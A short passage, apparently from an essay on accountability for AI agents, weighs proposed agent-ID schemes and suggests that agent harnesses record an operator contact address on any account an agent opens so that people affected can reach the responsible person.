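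Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services. That caution seems right. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work on a large scale.

A simpler way to get some of the benefit now would be for the harness to ask each operator for a contact address and add it to the profile of any account the agent opens. A forwarding address would keep the operator's name private, and a maintainer or anyone else affected by the agent could write to it right away instead of searching for the person responsible. Operators who intend harm would leave the address out or enter a false one, but an operator whose agent is misbehaving by accident would probably want to hear about it.
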